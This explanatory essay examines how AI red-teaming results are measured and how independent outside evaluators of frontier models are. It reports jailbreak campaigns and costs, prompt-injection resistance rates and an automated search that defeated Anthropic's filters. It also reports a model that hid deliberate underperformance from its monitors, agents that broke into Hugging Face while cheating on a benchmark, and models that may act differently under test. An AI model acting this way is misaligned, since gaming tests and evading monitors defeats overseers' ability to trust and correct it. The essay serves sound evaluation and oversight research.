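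A grader can distort a comparison between two systems even when it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each system succeed half the time and the grader judges 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of harmless answers from the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% from the second. Other researchers found that their graders often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

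Stating the budget solves part of the problem. For attacks that unfold over several messages, OpenAI now reports how often a model resists all *n* attempts, for different values of *n*. The same system card also gives a per-query figure for indirect prompt injection, which uses instructions hidden in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, a large improvement from 96.23%. But if attempts were independent, an attacker who made 1,000 of them would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

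### When a failed attack is evidence of safety

If a red team attacks the refund agent for a week and gets nothing, the agent may be secure or the team may be bad at this. Kaur's method for telling how much such a failure means uses two probabilities: the chance *q*₁ that the same procedure would break an unsafe system, and the chance *q*₀ that it would break an acceptable one. A failed campaign then provides

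log₂[(1 − *q*₀) / (1 − *q*₁)]

bits of evidence, and each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. Kaur uses the 90%/10% and 90%/85% pairs below as illustrations, not as measurements of any real team. The other rows apply the same formula.

| Chance of breaking an unsafe system | Chance of breaking an acceptable system | Bits from one failed campaign | Chance the system is unsafe after one failure, starting from 50% | Factor by which a success raises the odds that it is unsafe |
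|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 10% | 9 |
| 90% | 50% | 2.32 | 17% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 | 40% | 1.06 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 30% | 3% | 0.47 | 42% | 10 |

The first four procedures have the same success rate against unsafe systems, so a report that gave only that rate would make them look equally good. Five failed campaigns with success rates of 90% against unsafe systems and 85% against acceptable ones provide 2.92 bits of evidence that a system is acceptable. A single failed campaign with rates of 90% and 10% provides 3.17 bits. A tester using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to get the same evidence, if an unsafe model failed once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model failed half as often. The red team in the last row rarely succeeds even against unsafe systems, so its failures are weak evidence that a system is acceptable,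 but its successes are strong evidence that a system is unsafe.

AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, including well-defended ones, so it would be remarkable if its team failed to find one in the next model. Another success would prove that the model can be broken, but it would barely help anyone choose between two models.

#### Positive controls

To estimate *q*₁, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the fault. The retailer could plant a weakness in a copy of its refund agent, hide the copy among the systems to be attacked, and see how many teams find it. If nine out of ten teams find it, the estimate of *q*₁ is 90%, but with so few teams the 95% interval runs from about 56% to nearly 100%. If *q*₀ is 10%, a failed campaign would provide 3.17 bits of evidence with *q*₁ at 90%, but only about one bit with *q*₁ at 56%. A planted weakness may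 also be easier to find than a natural one.

Estimating *q*₀ is harder, because the tester needs a system already known to be acceptable. If none is available, Kaur suggests assuming a high *q*₀, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence. Kaur also warns that a model may be harder to break than the control was if it behaves differently when it recognises a test, in which case the calculation will overstate the evidence from a failed campaign.

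According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their red teams break these models. Anthropic published something close to such a report in early 2025, when it tested filters meant to stop universal jailbreaks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new AI security system falls to hackers within days* (2025) reports that in an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86% got past an unprotected version of Claude and fewer than 5% got past the protected one. The high success rate against the unprotected model shows that the attacks could work. The protected model also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests.

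FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, ran the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026. It tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). FAR.AI called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the estimated cost of finding a universal attack by random search.

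| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 ($24 for cybersecurity alone) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |

Hundreds of the attacks worked on the two weaker models, which served as positive controls for the stronger ones. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound, of the kind the rule of three roughly approximates. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the share that would work is probably below three in 1,000, so an attacker should expect to pay for at least 330 or so attempts to find one that works. The bound applies only to someone choosing attacks at random from FAR.AI's toolkit. For some models, expert guidance multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

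AISI had already broken GPT-5.6 in other ways. It found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing before the model's launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites the model's system card. OpenAI fixed the attacks AISI reported, so FAR.AI may have tested a more resistant version. But AISI expected further testing to find similar attacks, and FAR.AI warns that its result is not proof of safety.

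#### What counts as one trial

An expert who sends 100 messages and adjusts each one based on the last reply has run one trial. If the first idea could not have worked, the other 99 messages may have had no chance either. Kaur counts a second trial only when someone starts again with a different attacker or random seed and no shared information. Treating every message as a trial would make a long, unsuccessful campaign look like overwhelming evidence of safety. Even attempts by separate teams may count as fewer trials if the teams all learned the same techniques from the same papers.

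Anthropic ran a bounty program to test its filters, with $15,000 in prize money on offer. The 183 people it recruited spent about 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answered with a single jailbreak. If each person counts as an independent trial of about 16 hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one success in 61. If 10,000 similar people made a similar effort, that bound would allow about 160 of them to succeed.

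Anthropic then opened a newer version to the public in February 2025. Participants spent about 3,700 hours and sent 300,000 messages, and within six days one of them passed all eight levels of the challenge. Anthropic's Jan Leike said at the time that nobody had found a single jailbreak that worked on every level. The public result is compatible with the earlier one because the filters had changed and the public challenge allowed a different attack at each level. One complete success in 300,000 messages would be a tiny attack success rate, but an attacker who wants the answers needs to get them only once.

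### Time to jailbreak

If skilled attackers nearly always succeed, the time they need is a better guide to a system's defences than whether they succeed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*, AISI reported in May 2024 that four leading chatbots gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when its researchers repeated basic attacks five times. Rates that close to 100% make it hard to distinguish one model from another.

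AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures safeguards by how long experts need to get past them. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. But between two systems released six months apart, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

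That is good evidence of progress, but the size of the improvement is uncertain because each figure comes from a single test. In the 10-minute test, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes exclude the time others spent discovering it. The second system needed a new attack. If the expert had found a published one for that system too, the two times might have been nearly equal. AISI also notes that a compliant answer may be inaccurate, or too technical for a beginner to use, and it expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

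Progress has also been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of AISI's red team describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harms. A buyer who saw only the biological result would badly overestimate how well the model resists other harmful requests, such as for help with fraud. More capable models aren't reliably better defended either. Across the models in the Gray Swan competition, a standard measure of capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much effort companies put into their defences. Models whose weights anyone can download are especially hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't patch copies it no longer controls.

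AISI's newest published results are for cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours to develop in spring 2026 and worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. The results for GPT-5.6 followed in July. These tests covered a different kind of misuse from the earlier one, so comparing the six hours with the earlier seven hours can't show that safeguards have stopped improving.

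Expert time may also lose its value as a measure once attackers automate the work. In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated search had defeated Anthropic's filters. Human attackers had fully succeeded against them only once in more than 3,700 hours.

### Red teaming as a show

Some critics think much red teaming is done for appearances. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues found that the term covers very different activities, and argued that presenting it as a solution to every risk verges on security theatre. A company can choose the attackers, decide when they stop, and present the hours they spent as a finding.

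Claude Fable 5 is a good example for the critics. Before its release, Anthropic ran a bounty of more than 1,000 hours that produced no universal jailbreak, according to the technology blog XOOMAR. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and three days later the US government restricted it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic disputed an early claim that someone had jailbroken the model. The bounty's result may well have been accurate, since a jailbreak can be serious without being universal, but it was a mistake to infer from it that no serious jailbreak would soon appear.

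Tests can also end before the product is finished. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour result therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and there is no corresponding result for the ones OpenAI released.

Kaur accepts many of the criticisms of attack success rates but rejects the conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless. After thalidomide and other drug disasters, regulators kept clinical trials but required them to be large enough to support companies' claims, with the analysis planned in advance. Kaur likewise wants red teams to state the number of independent trials, the result on a positive control, and the claim that the evidence supports.

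The charge of theatre fits a bare count of hours quite well, but not FAR.AI's comparison, in which two of four companies did badly under the same attacks, or AISI's timings, which could have come out showing no improvement. Chouldechova and colleagues also don't criticise red teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour. Finding a way to steal from the refund agent is useful even if nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

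### From red-team effort to a safety claim

Even a careful timing doesn't show whether seven hours is enough to stop anyone. A safety case is meant to answer questions like this. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard and describes two kinds for misuse. The argument in an inability case is that the model lacks the skill to help with the harm. In a control case, the argument is that even though the model has the skill, safeguards keep it from people who would misuse it.

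*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for an imaginary developer that wants to show its assistant adds less than a threshold amount of expected harm per year. The developer is worried about novices with less than $30,000, who would need more than two weeks of work to have any chance of causing a large-scale harm.

1. Specialists in the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need.
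2. Red-team members try to get the requests answered. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as an unprotected model would give. The result is a curve for each member, showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. The developer adds this time to the curves, so the main team doesn't have to keep stopping to open accounts.
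4. The developer combines the curves and extends them to estimate *E*(*r*), the total time a novice would spend evading safeguards to get *r* requests answered.
5. An "uplift model" turns that time into risk.

The expected harm per year is

*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*. If a novice with an unprotected model can make *Q* useful requests a day, *r* requests take *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days, so

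*p*(with safeguards, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(without safeguards, after *r*/*Q* days).

A novice can therefore reach the same chance of success as before, but only later, when many others would have given up. The developer calculates the risk that the assistant adds by subtracting the risk that would exist without it.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 novices a year attempt some large-scale harm, and each needs answers to 60 requests, after which each has a 1% chance of success. With an unprotected assistant, getting the answers takes 30 days, and 40 of the 100 persist that long, so the expected number of successes is 0.4 a year. The red team finds that evading the safeguards would add 90 days. If only two novices would persist for 120 days, the expected number falls to 0.02 a year. If it would have been 0.01 a year without any assistant, the assistant adds 0.01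 a year, or one success in 100 years.

#### After release

The estimate can quickly become outdated if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because novices can then copy it without spending the 90 days. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep the red team working after release and let it search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks. If the risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer must fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month.

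Clymer and colleagues check whether a month is soon enough by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because novices still need time to carry out their plans. The argument doesn't work for harms that someone can cause with a few requests in a few days, and they leave those as an open problem.

This continuing work matters a great deal given AISI's timings, because seven hours of expert work is a small obstacle to a plan that takes weeks. If experts can find a universal jailbreak that quickly and novices can get hold of it, the safety case depends mostly on how soon the developer notices and responds.

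#### The weakest link

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and admit that some are false, although they think a developer can err on the side of caution with each. They assume, for instance, that attempts are independent and arrive at a steady rate, that safeguards affect risk only by slowing people down, and that novices would make the same requests in the same order whether or not they had to evade safeguards. A novice who gave up on the difficult requests and looked up the answers elsewhere would violate the last assumption.

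The case also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That argument is weaker now that OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to underperform in an evaluation, could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had to push the model into doing this, so the finding doesn't show that the model tends to do it.

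The weakest part of the argument is probably the estimate of how many people would try and how long they would persist. Red-team results can't supply either number. In the invented example, if ten novices would persist for 120 days instead of two, the assistant would add 0.09 successes a year instead of 0.01. The ninefold difference comes entirely from a guess about the patience of people whom nobody has observed. Clymer and colleagues cite expert assessment as the evidence for this and several other steps. The uplift model at least lets critics see which number to dispute, and although Clymer and colleagues call it a toy with highly uncertain inputs, they think it is generally better than no model.

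The retailer is in a better position, because fraud is common enough to leave records. Suppose its red team needs $2,000 worth of skilled work to find a trick that gets past the refund agent. The payment tool rejects refunds above $200, so a fraudster would have to use the trick ten times to recover the cost. If the agent makes 2,800 payments a week and staff check 200 of them at random, they have about a 52% chance of checking at least one of those ten. The retailer can check its guess about how many fraudsters would accept those odds against its fraud losses from previous years.

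## What makes an outside test independent

The refund agent's specification requires an outside tester to repeat the retailer's measurement every year. If the retailer picks and pays the tester, decides which chats it may read and can stop it from publishing, customers learn very little from a clean report, because a faulty agent could get one almost as easily as a sound one.

A test can be independent in one respect and compromised in another. Readers of an outside report need to know who paid for it, who set its scope, how much access and time the tester had, who could block publication, and whether the tested version is the one people use.

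### Who pays

A tester who depends on a developer's money has a reason to avoid findings that could end the contract. The tester can do this without lying, by choosing a slightly easier test or giving the system the benefit of the doubt in borderline cases, and nobody reading the report would notice.

Financial auditing has had this problem for much longer, since companies usually pay the firms that audit their accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts. In 2002 the US Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also created a body to inspect audit firms and gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of the company's board instead of its managers, though the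 company still pays for the audit.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings repeated. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result doesn't show how much the source of the auditors' pay mattered by itself.

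AI testers have less protection than accountants. An accountant who disagrees with a client can point to published accounting rules, but an AI tester often has to negotiate with the developer over what counts as a failure.

In September 2026, Anthropic hired the consulting company Accenture to supply embedded evaluators, who work inside an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists them: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business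 with it, and no payment should depend on the findings.

Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business. It has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Arthur Andersen was in a similar position with Enron, because a harsh audit would have risked a larger relationship. Anthropic defends paying Accenture directly by saying the work is urgent, but agrees that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

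A tester that refuses the developer's money may still not be independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and was in talks to evaluate Anthropic at its own expense. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposals for managing such conflicts. Auditors would disclose financial relationships, wait before moving between audit and industry jobs, and use standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. A body modelled on the one Congress created for accountants would inspect the auditors. Some of the people behind the proposals work for METR and other organisations that would gain from more auditing, so their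 claims about demand need close scrutiny. Their interest is a weak reason to reject the rules, though, because the rules would mostly constrain them.

Judging by the evidence from Gujarat, the best arrangement seems to be to pay testers from a pooled fund and have someone other than the developer assign them. Financial auditing suggests that direct payment can be tolerable as long as the company can't easily dismiss the auditor and someone else checks the auditor's work. AI testing doesn't yet have either safeguard.

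### Who sets the scope

A report can be accurate and still mislead if the developer chose a narrow question. If the retailer asks only whether its agent ever pays the wrong account, the tester may correctly answer no and never mention that the agent presses distressed customers to accept store credit.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay because publishing a weakness before it is fixed would help attackers. A list of areas is a reasonable starting point, but it is likely to miss the developer's blind spots.

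Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own metrics and change the scope as issues emerge. They also warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from a test of one component. A tester who examines only a model can't find out whether the company's monitors cover it everywhere staff use it, or what managers do when a monitor raises an alarm.

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes open-ended work in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular capability or risk. This gives the teams some freedom, but less than choosing the question would.

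### Access and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts a tester's access to the model into three kinds. A tester with black-box access can send the model messages and read its answers, and sometimes its reasoning text. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. A tester with white-box access can retrain the model and inspect all of its internal activity.

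A tester also needs enough time and information about the model. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three access levels and match each to a phrase in the EU's Code of Practice. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

| Level | Model access | Information | Where it might be enough | Phrase in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates; models that pose little large-scale risk | "Best practice" |
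| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with a significant jump in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability; releases that depend on the test results | "More innovative" processes |

Developers can give outside testers information about the training data, the developer's own test results and the design of the safeguards. Testers can then try tests the developer hasn't run, and check the company's claims instead of repeating them.

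#### Missed dangers

Testers with limited access can miss a danger. Suppose a tester asks a model for help with a cyberattack and it replies that it can't. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and be refusing. A tester who can read the model's reasoning text, or use a version trained without refusals, has a good chance of telling which. A tester with neither may report that the model is incapable when a jailbreak could get it to help.

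Limits on use can have the same effect. A tester who has five days and may send the refund agent 1,000 chats a day can run at most 5,000 chats. By the rule of three, even if none of them failed, the test would support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,700, while the retailer's limit is 1 in 10,000. Grey-box access can make up for some of this, because a tester who sees the probability of a harmful answer doesn't have to wait for the answer to appear.

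Charnock and colleagues also cite evidence that testers who can examine a model's internal activity attack it more effectively than testers who can only send it messages. This access matters most when testers find nothing, since a successful attack using only messages already proves that the system can be broken.

#### False alarms

A tester with too little access can also be unable to clear a safe system. Suppose a tester has the refund agent's model but not its payment tool. The model agrees to a $500 refund, and the tester reports a severe failure. In the real system, the payment tool would have rejected the refund because it exceeds $200. The tester accurately observed what the model did, but didn't show that the retailer could lose money.

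Other false alarms come from mistakes in the test itself, such as a faulty answer key or a grader that misreads a harmless reply. A tester with enough time can rerun the test and look into a surprising result before publishing. Developers therefore also benefit from giving testers more than a few days.

Outside testers often get little time. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some other evaluations last more than 20 working days.

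Outside testers with privileged access can still have too little time. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers who investigated the incident at OpenAI at first had two days on site, later extended to six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

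#### The cost of access

Giving evaluators access creates risks and extra work for the developer. An evaluator who learns how the safety filters work could leak information that helps attackers. The probabilities that come with grey-box access can reveal a model's size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Supervising outsiders also takes up staff time.

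Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and records of every file an auditor opens. That seems right for access to documents and models, but these methods work less well for what evaluators remember, which is one reason for the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues propose between audit and industry jobs.

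### Who can block publication

If a developer can suppress unfavorable reports, a favorable one loses much of its value. Kaur gives the hypothetical example of a red team that breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If this team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Suppose the developer hires three such teams, working independently, and publishes only one report, from a team that failed. An unsafe system will produce at least one such report 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³), and an acceptable system almost always will.

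| Teams hired | Chance that an unsafe system yields a clean report | Factor by which the published report cuts the odds that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9 |
| 3 | 27% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 65% | 1.5 |

Readers who don't know how many teams the developer hired can't make this correction. A public list of every test a developer commissions, made before the results come in, would solve the problem. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason.

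Most developers can remove parts of a report instead of suppressing all of it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

METR and Redwood Research accepted tighter terms that summer, when each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its system for monitoring AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received all 61 pages of their report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. The evaluators also agreed not to disclose the redactions independently, but they still published unfavourable findings.

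Some redaction is necessary because a full account of how to evade a monitor would help attackers. But if evaluators can't disclose that they removed something, readers may think they found no problems beyond those in the report. Letting evaluators state how much they removed, and whether it affects the conclusion, would mislead fewer readers while still protecting nearly as many secrets.

### Which version the tester sees

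Outside testers often work on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, because the final version isn't ready. Training may continue after the test, and the developer may add filters or instructions that make the released system safer or more dangerous than the one tested.

Giving testers both early and final versions reduces the problem. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as final release candidates. Testers can also repeat a sample of their tests on the public product after launch. A large difference in results would suggest that something had changed, although a small sample would miss a change in rare failures.

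Monitoring systems change too. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's as it stood on 21 July, while the company was still expanding it. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes. Their report is therefore good evidence about the July system, but weaker evidence about the current one.

Testing only the final version can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor's training. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in also arose well before a final test could have caught it. The released version matters most for a product like the refund agent, but outsiders also need to see earlier versions when a developer's staff run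 powerful unreleased agents every day.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues combine many of these conditions into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. An AAL-2 auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. At higher levels, the auditor assumes even less and examines all relevant systems and procedures. Only an AAL-4 auditor can rule out that the company has deceived it about something important.

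Suppose a developer claims that its monitor checked every run by its AI agents in June. An AAL-1 auditor might test the monitor on runs the company supplies, and could conclude that it works well on those. An AAL-2 auditor might read internal records and question engineers, and could conclude that the company seems to have applied the monitor everywhere it should. An AAL-3 auditor would check more of those records against the systems that produced them. An AAL-4 auditor would have to show, to support the claim, that the company wasn't hiding runs on computers it never mentioned.

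Brundage and colleagues published the levels in January 2026 and described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for all developers of the most capable systems, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At the time, most outside assessments used only public products and information. Developers that offered more did so through individually negotiated contracts, which let them influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

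They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now, for both technical and organisational reasons. One difficulty is that to rule out deception, an auditor has to establish that no evidence is missing, and a company can't prove this by handing over more documents. The auditor might need to account for all of the company's computing without learning secrets unrelated to safety. Tools exist for checking data without revealing it, but Charnock and colleagues report that the tools must become easier to use and more efficient at large computations. For example, secure enclaves, which are sealed computing environments where an outsider can run approved analyses, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

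The levels would help readers compare reports if someone other than the auditor and its client decided which level an audit had reached. Otherwise a company could advertise an AAL-2 audit as freely as the retailer could advertise a "99.99% safe" agent. The levels also rank how much confidence an audit provides, not its verdict, so a company could undergo a deep audit and fail it.

### Published rules and laws

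Governments have so far written more about how to run a test than about how to keep it independent. *Best Practice* (July 2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance to third-party evaluators who run tests with automated graders. Ten governments and government bodies belong to the network, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union.

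The network tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to explain why the chosen benchmark measures it. They should check the graders against human judgements on a representative sample, and record every change they make to the procedure. When comparing models, they should score all answers in the same way, but they may word the questions differently for each model if the aim is to find the most it can do. These rules would prevent many of the mistakes that lead evaluators to miss dangers or raise false alarms.

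But an evaluator could follow all of the network's practices even if the developer paid for the test, chose the benchmark and edited the report. The network also leaves red teaming, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results to other documents. A tester of the refund agent could use many of the practices but would need further guidance on testing agents.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, addresses the relationship between the tester and the developer more directly. It sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristics under test. Charnock and colleagues object that it doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary. A general rule like this will suit many kinds of test, but it gives a tester little basis for disagreeing when a developer insists that a week of black-box access is enough.

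The EU Code of Practice has the same weakness, since signatories can disagree about which access is "appropriate". It does require evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test. If the mapping in the table above is right, a company could satisfy the Code's "best practice" wording by giving testers black-box access and minimal information, the lowest of the three access levels. Charnock and colleagues expect these standards to change.

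In 2028, Illinois will begin requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Until then, most outside scrutiny of American companies will depend on voluntary promises such as the White House accord.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same day to do likewise, giving them "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first agreements in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on OpenAI's description, as quoted by ITPro and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

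| Assessor | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has preliminary agreement |
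| Transluce | Find gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal activity during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |

Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's task looks more like consulting than auditing. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an adviser who helps fix a training run isn't well placed to judge it afterwards.

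#### Apollo's terms

Apollo Research has published the most about its terms. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that the team will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. The team will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

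Apollo can examine relevant code, data and training records, and can query intermediate versions of the models, but only for agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not simply because it is unfavourable.

The same principle applies to publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding because it looks bad. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess. METR and Redwood did not have that right in the summer. It is probably the most valuable term in the agreement, because without it readers might be reassured when a report doesn't mention a risk.

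The rules on conversations are stricter. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Apollo can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records Apollo can see don't settle it, Apollo may not report what the engineer said, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

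#### Whether OpenAI has kept its promise

In its defence, OpenAI says embedded evaluation is new and has no agreed standards. In a statement quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the company said it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said assessors will see some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to the main safety claims.

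There are reasonable arguments for some of the limits. An evaluator investigating sabotage by models doesn't need to see sales forecasts or every unreleased design, and AI companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to rivals. An engineer's casual remark can also be wrong, whereas OpenAI would find it hard to disown a formal statement.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the limits go much too far. She told the station that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees who aren't on the approved list can contact Apollo's team, but the team has to inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could discourage employees who have something awkward to report.

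METR's assessment will also be narrower than METR wanted. In October, it proposed that outside researchers should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope is less extensive.

The critics are right that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. An employee studying sabotage could read colleagues' messages and talk to them in person, and Apollo's team can't freely do either. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics, though he welcomes the pilot and praises the choice of assessors. He finds it plausible that the agreements are part of OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord, as the company says, but the accord asks for less than Altman promised.

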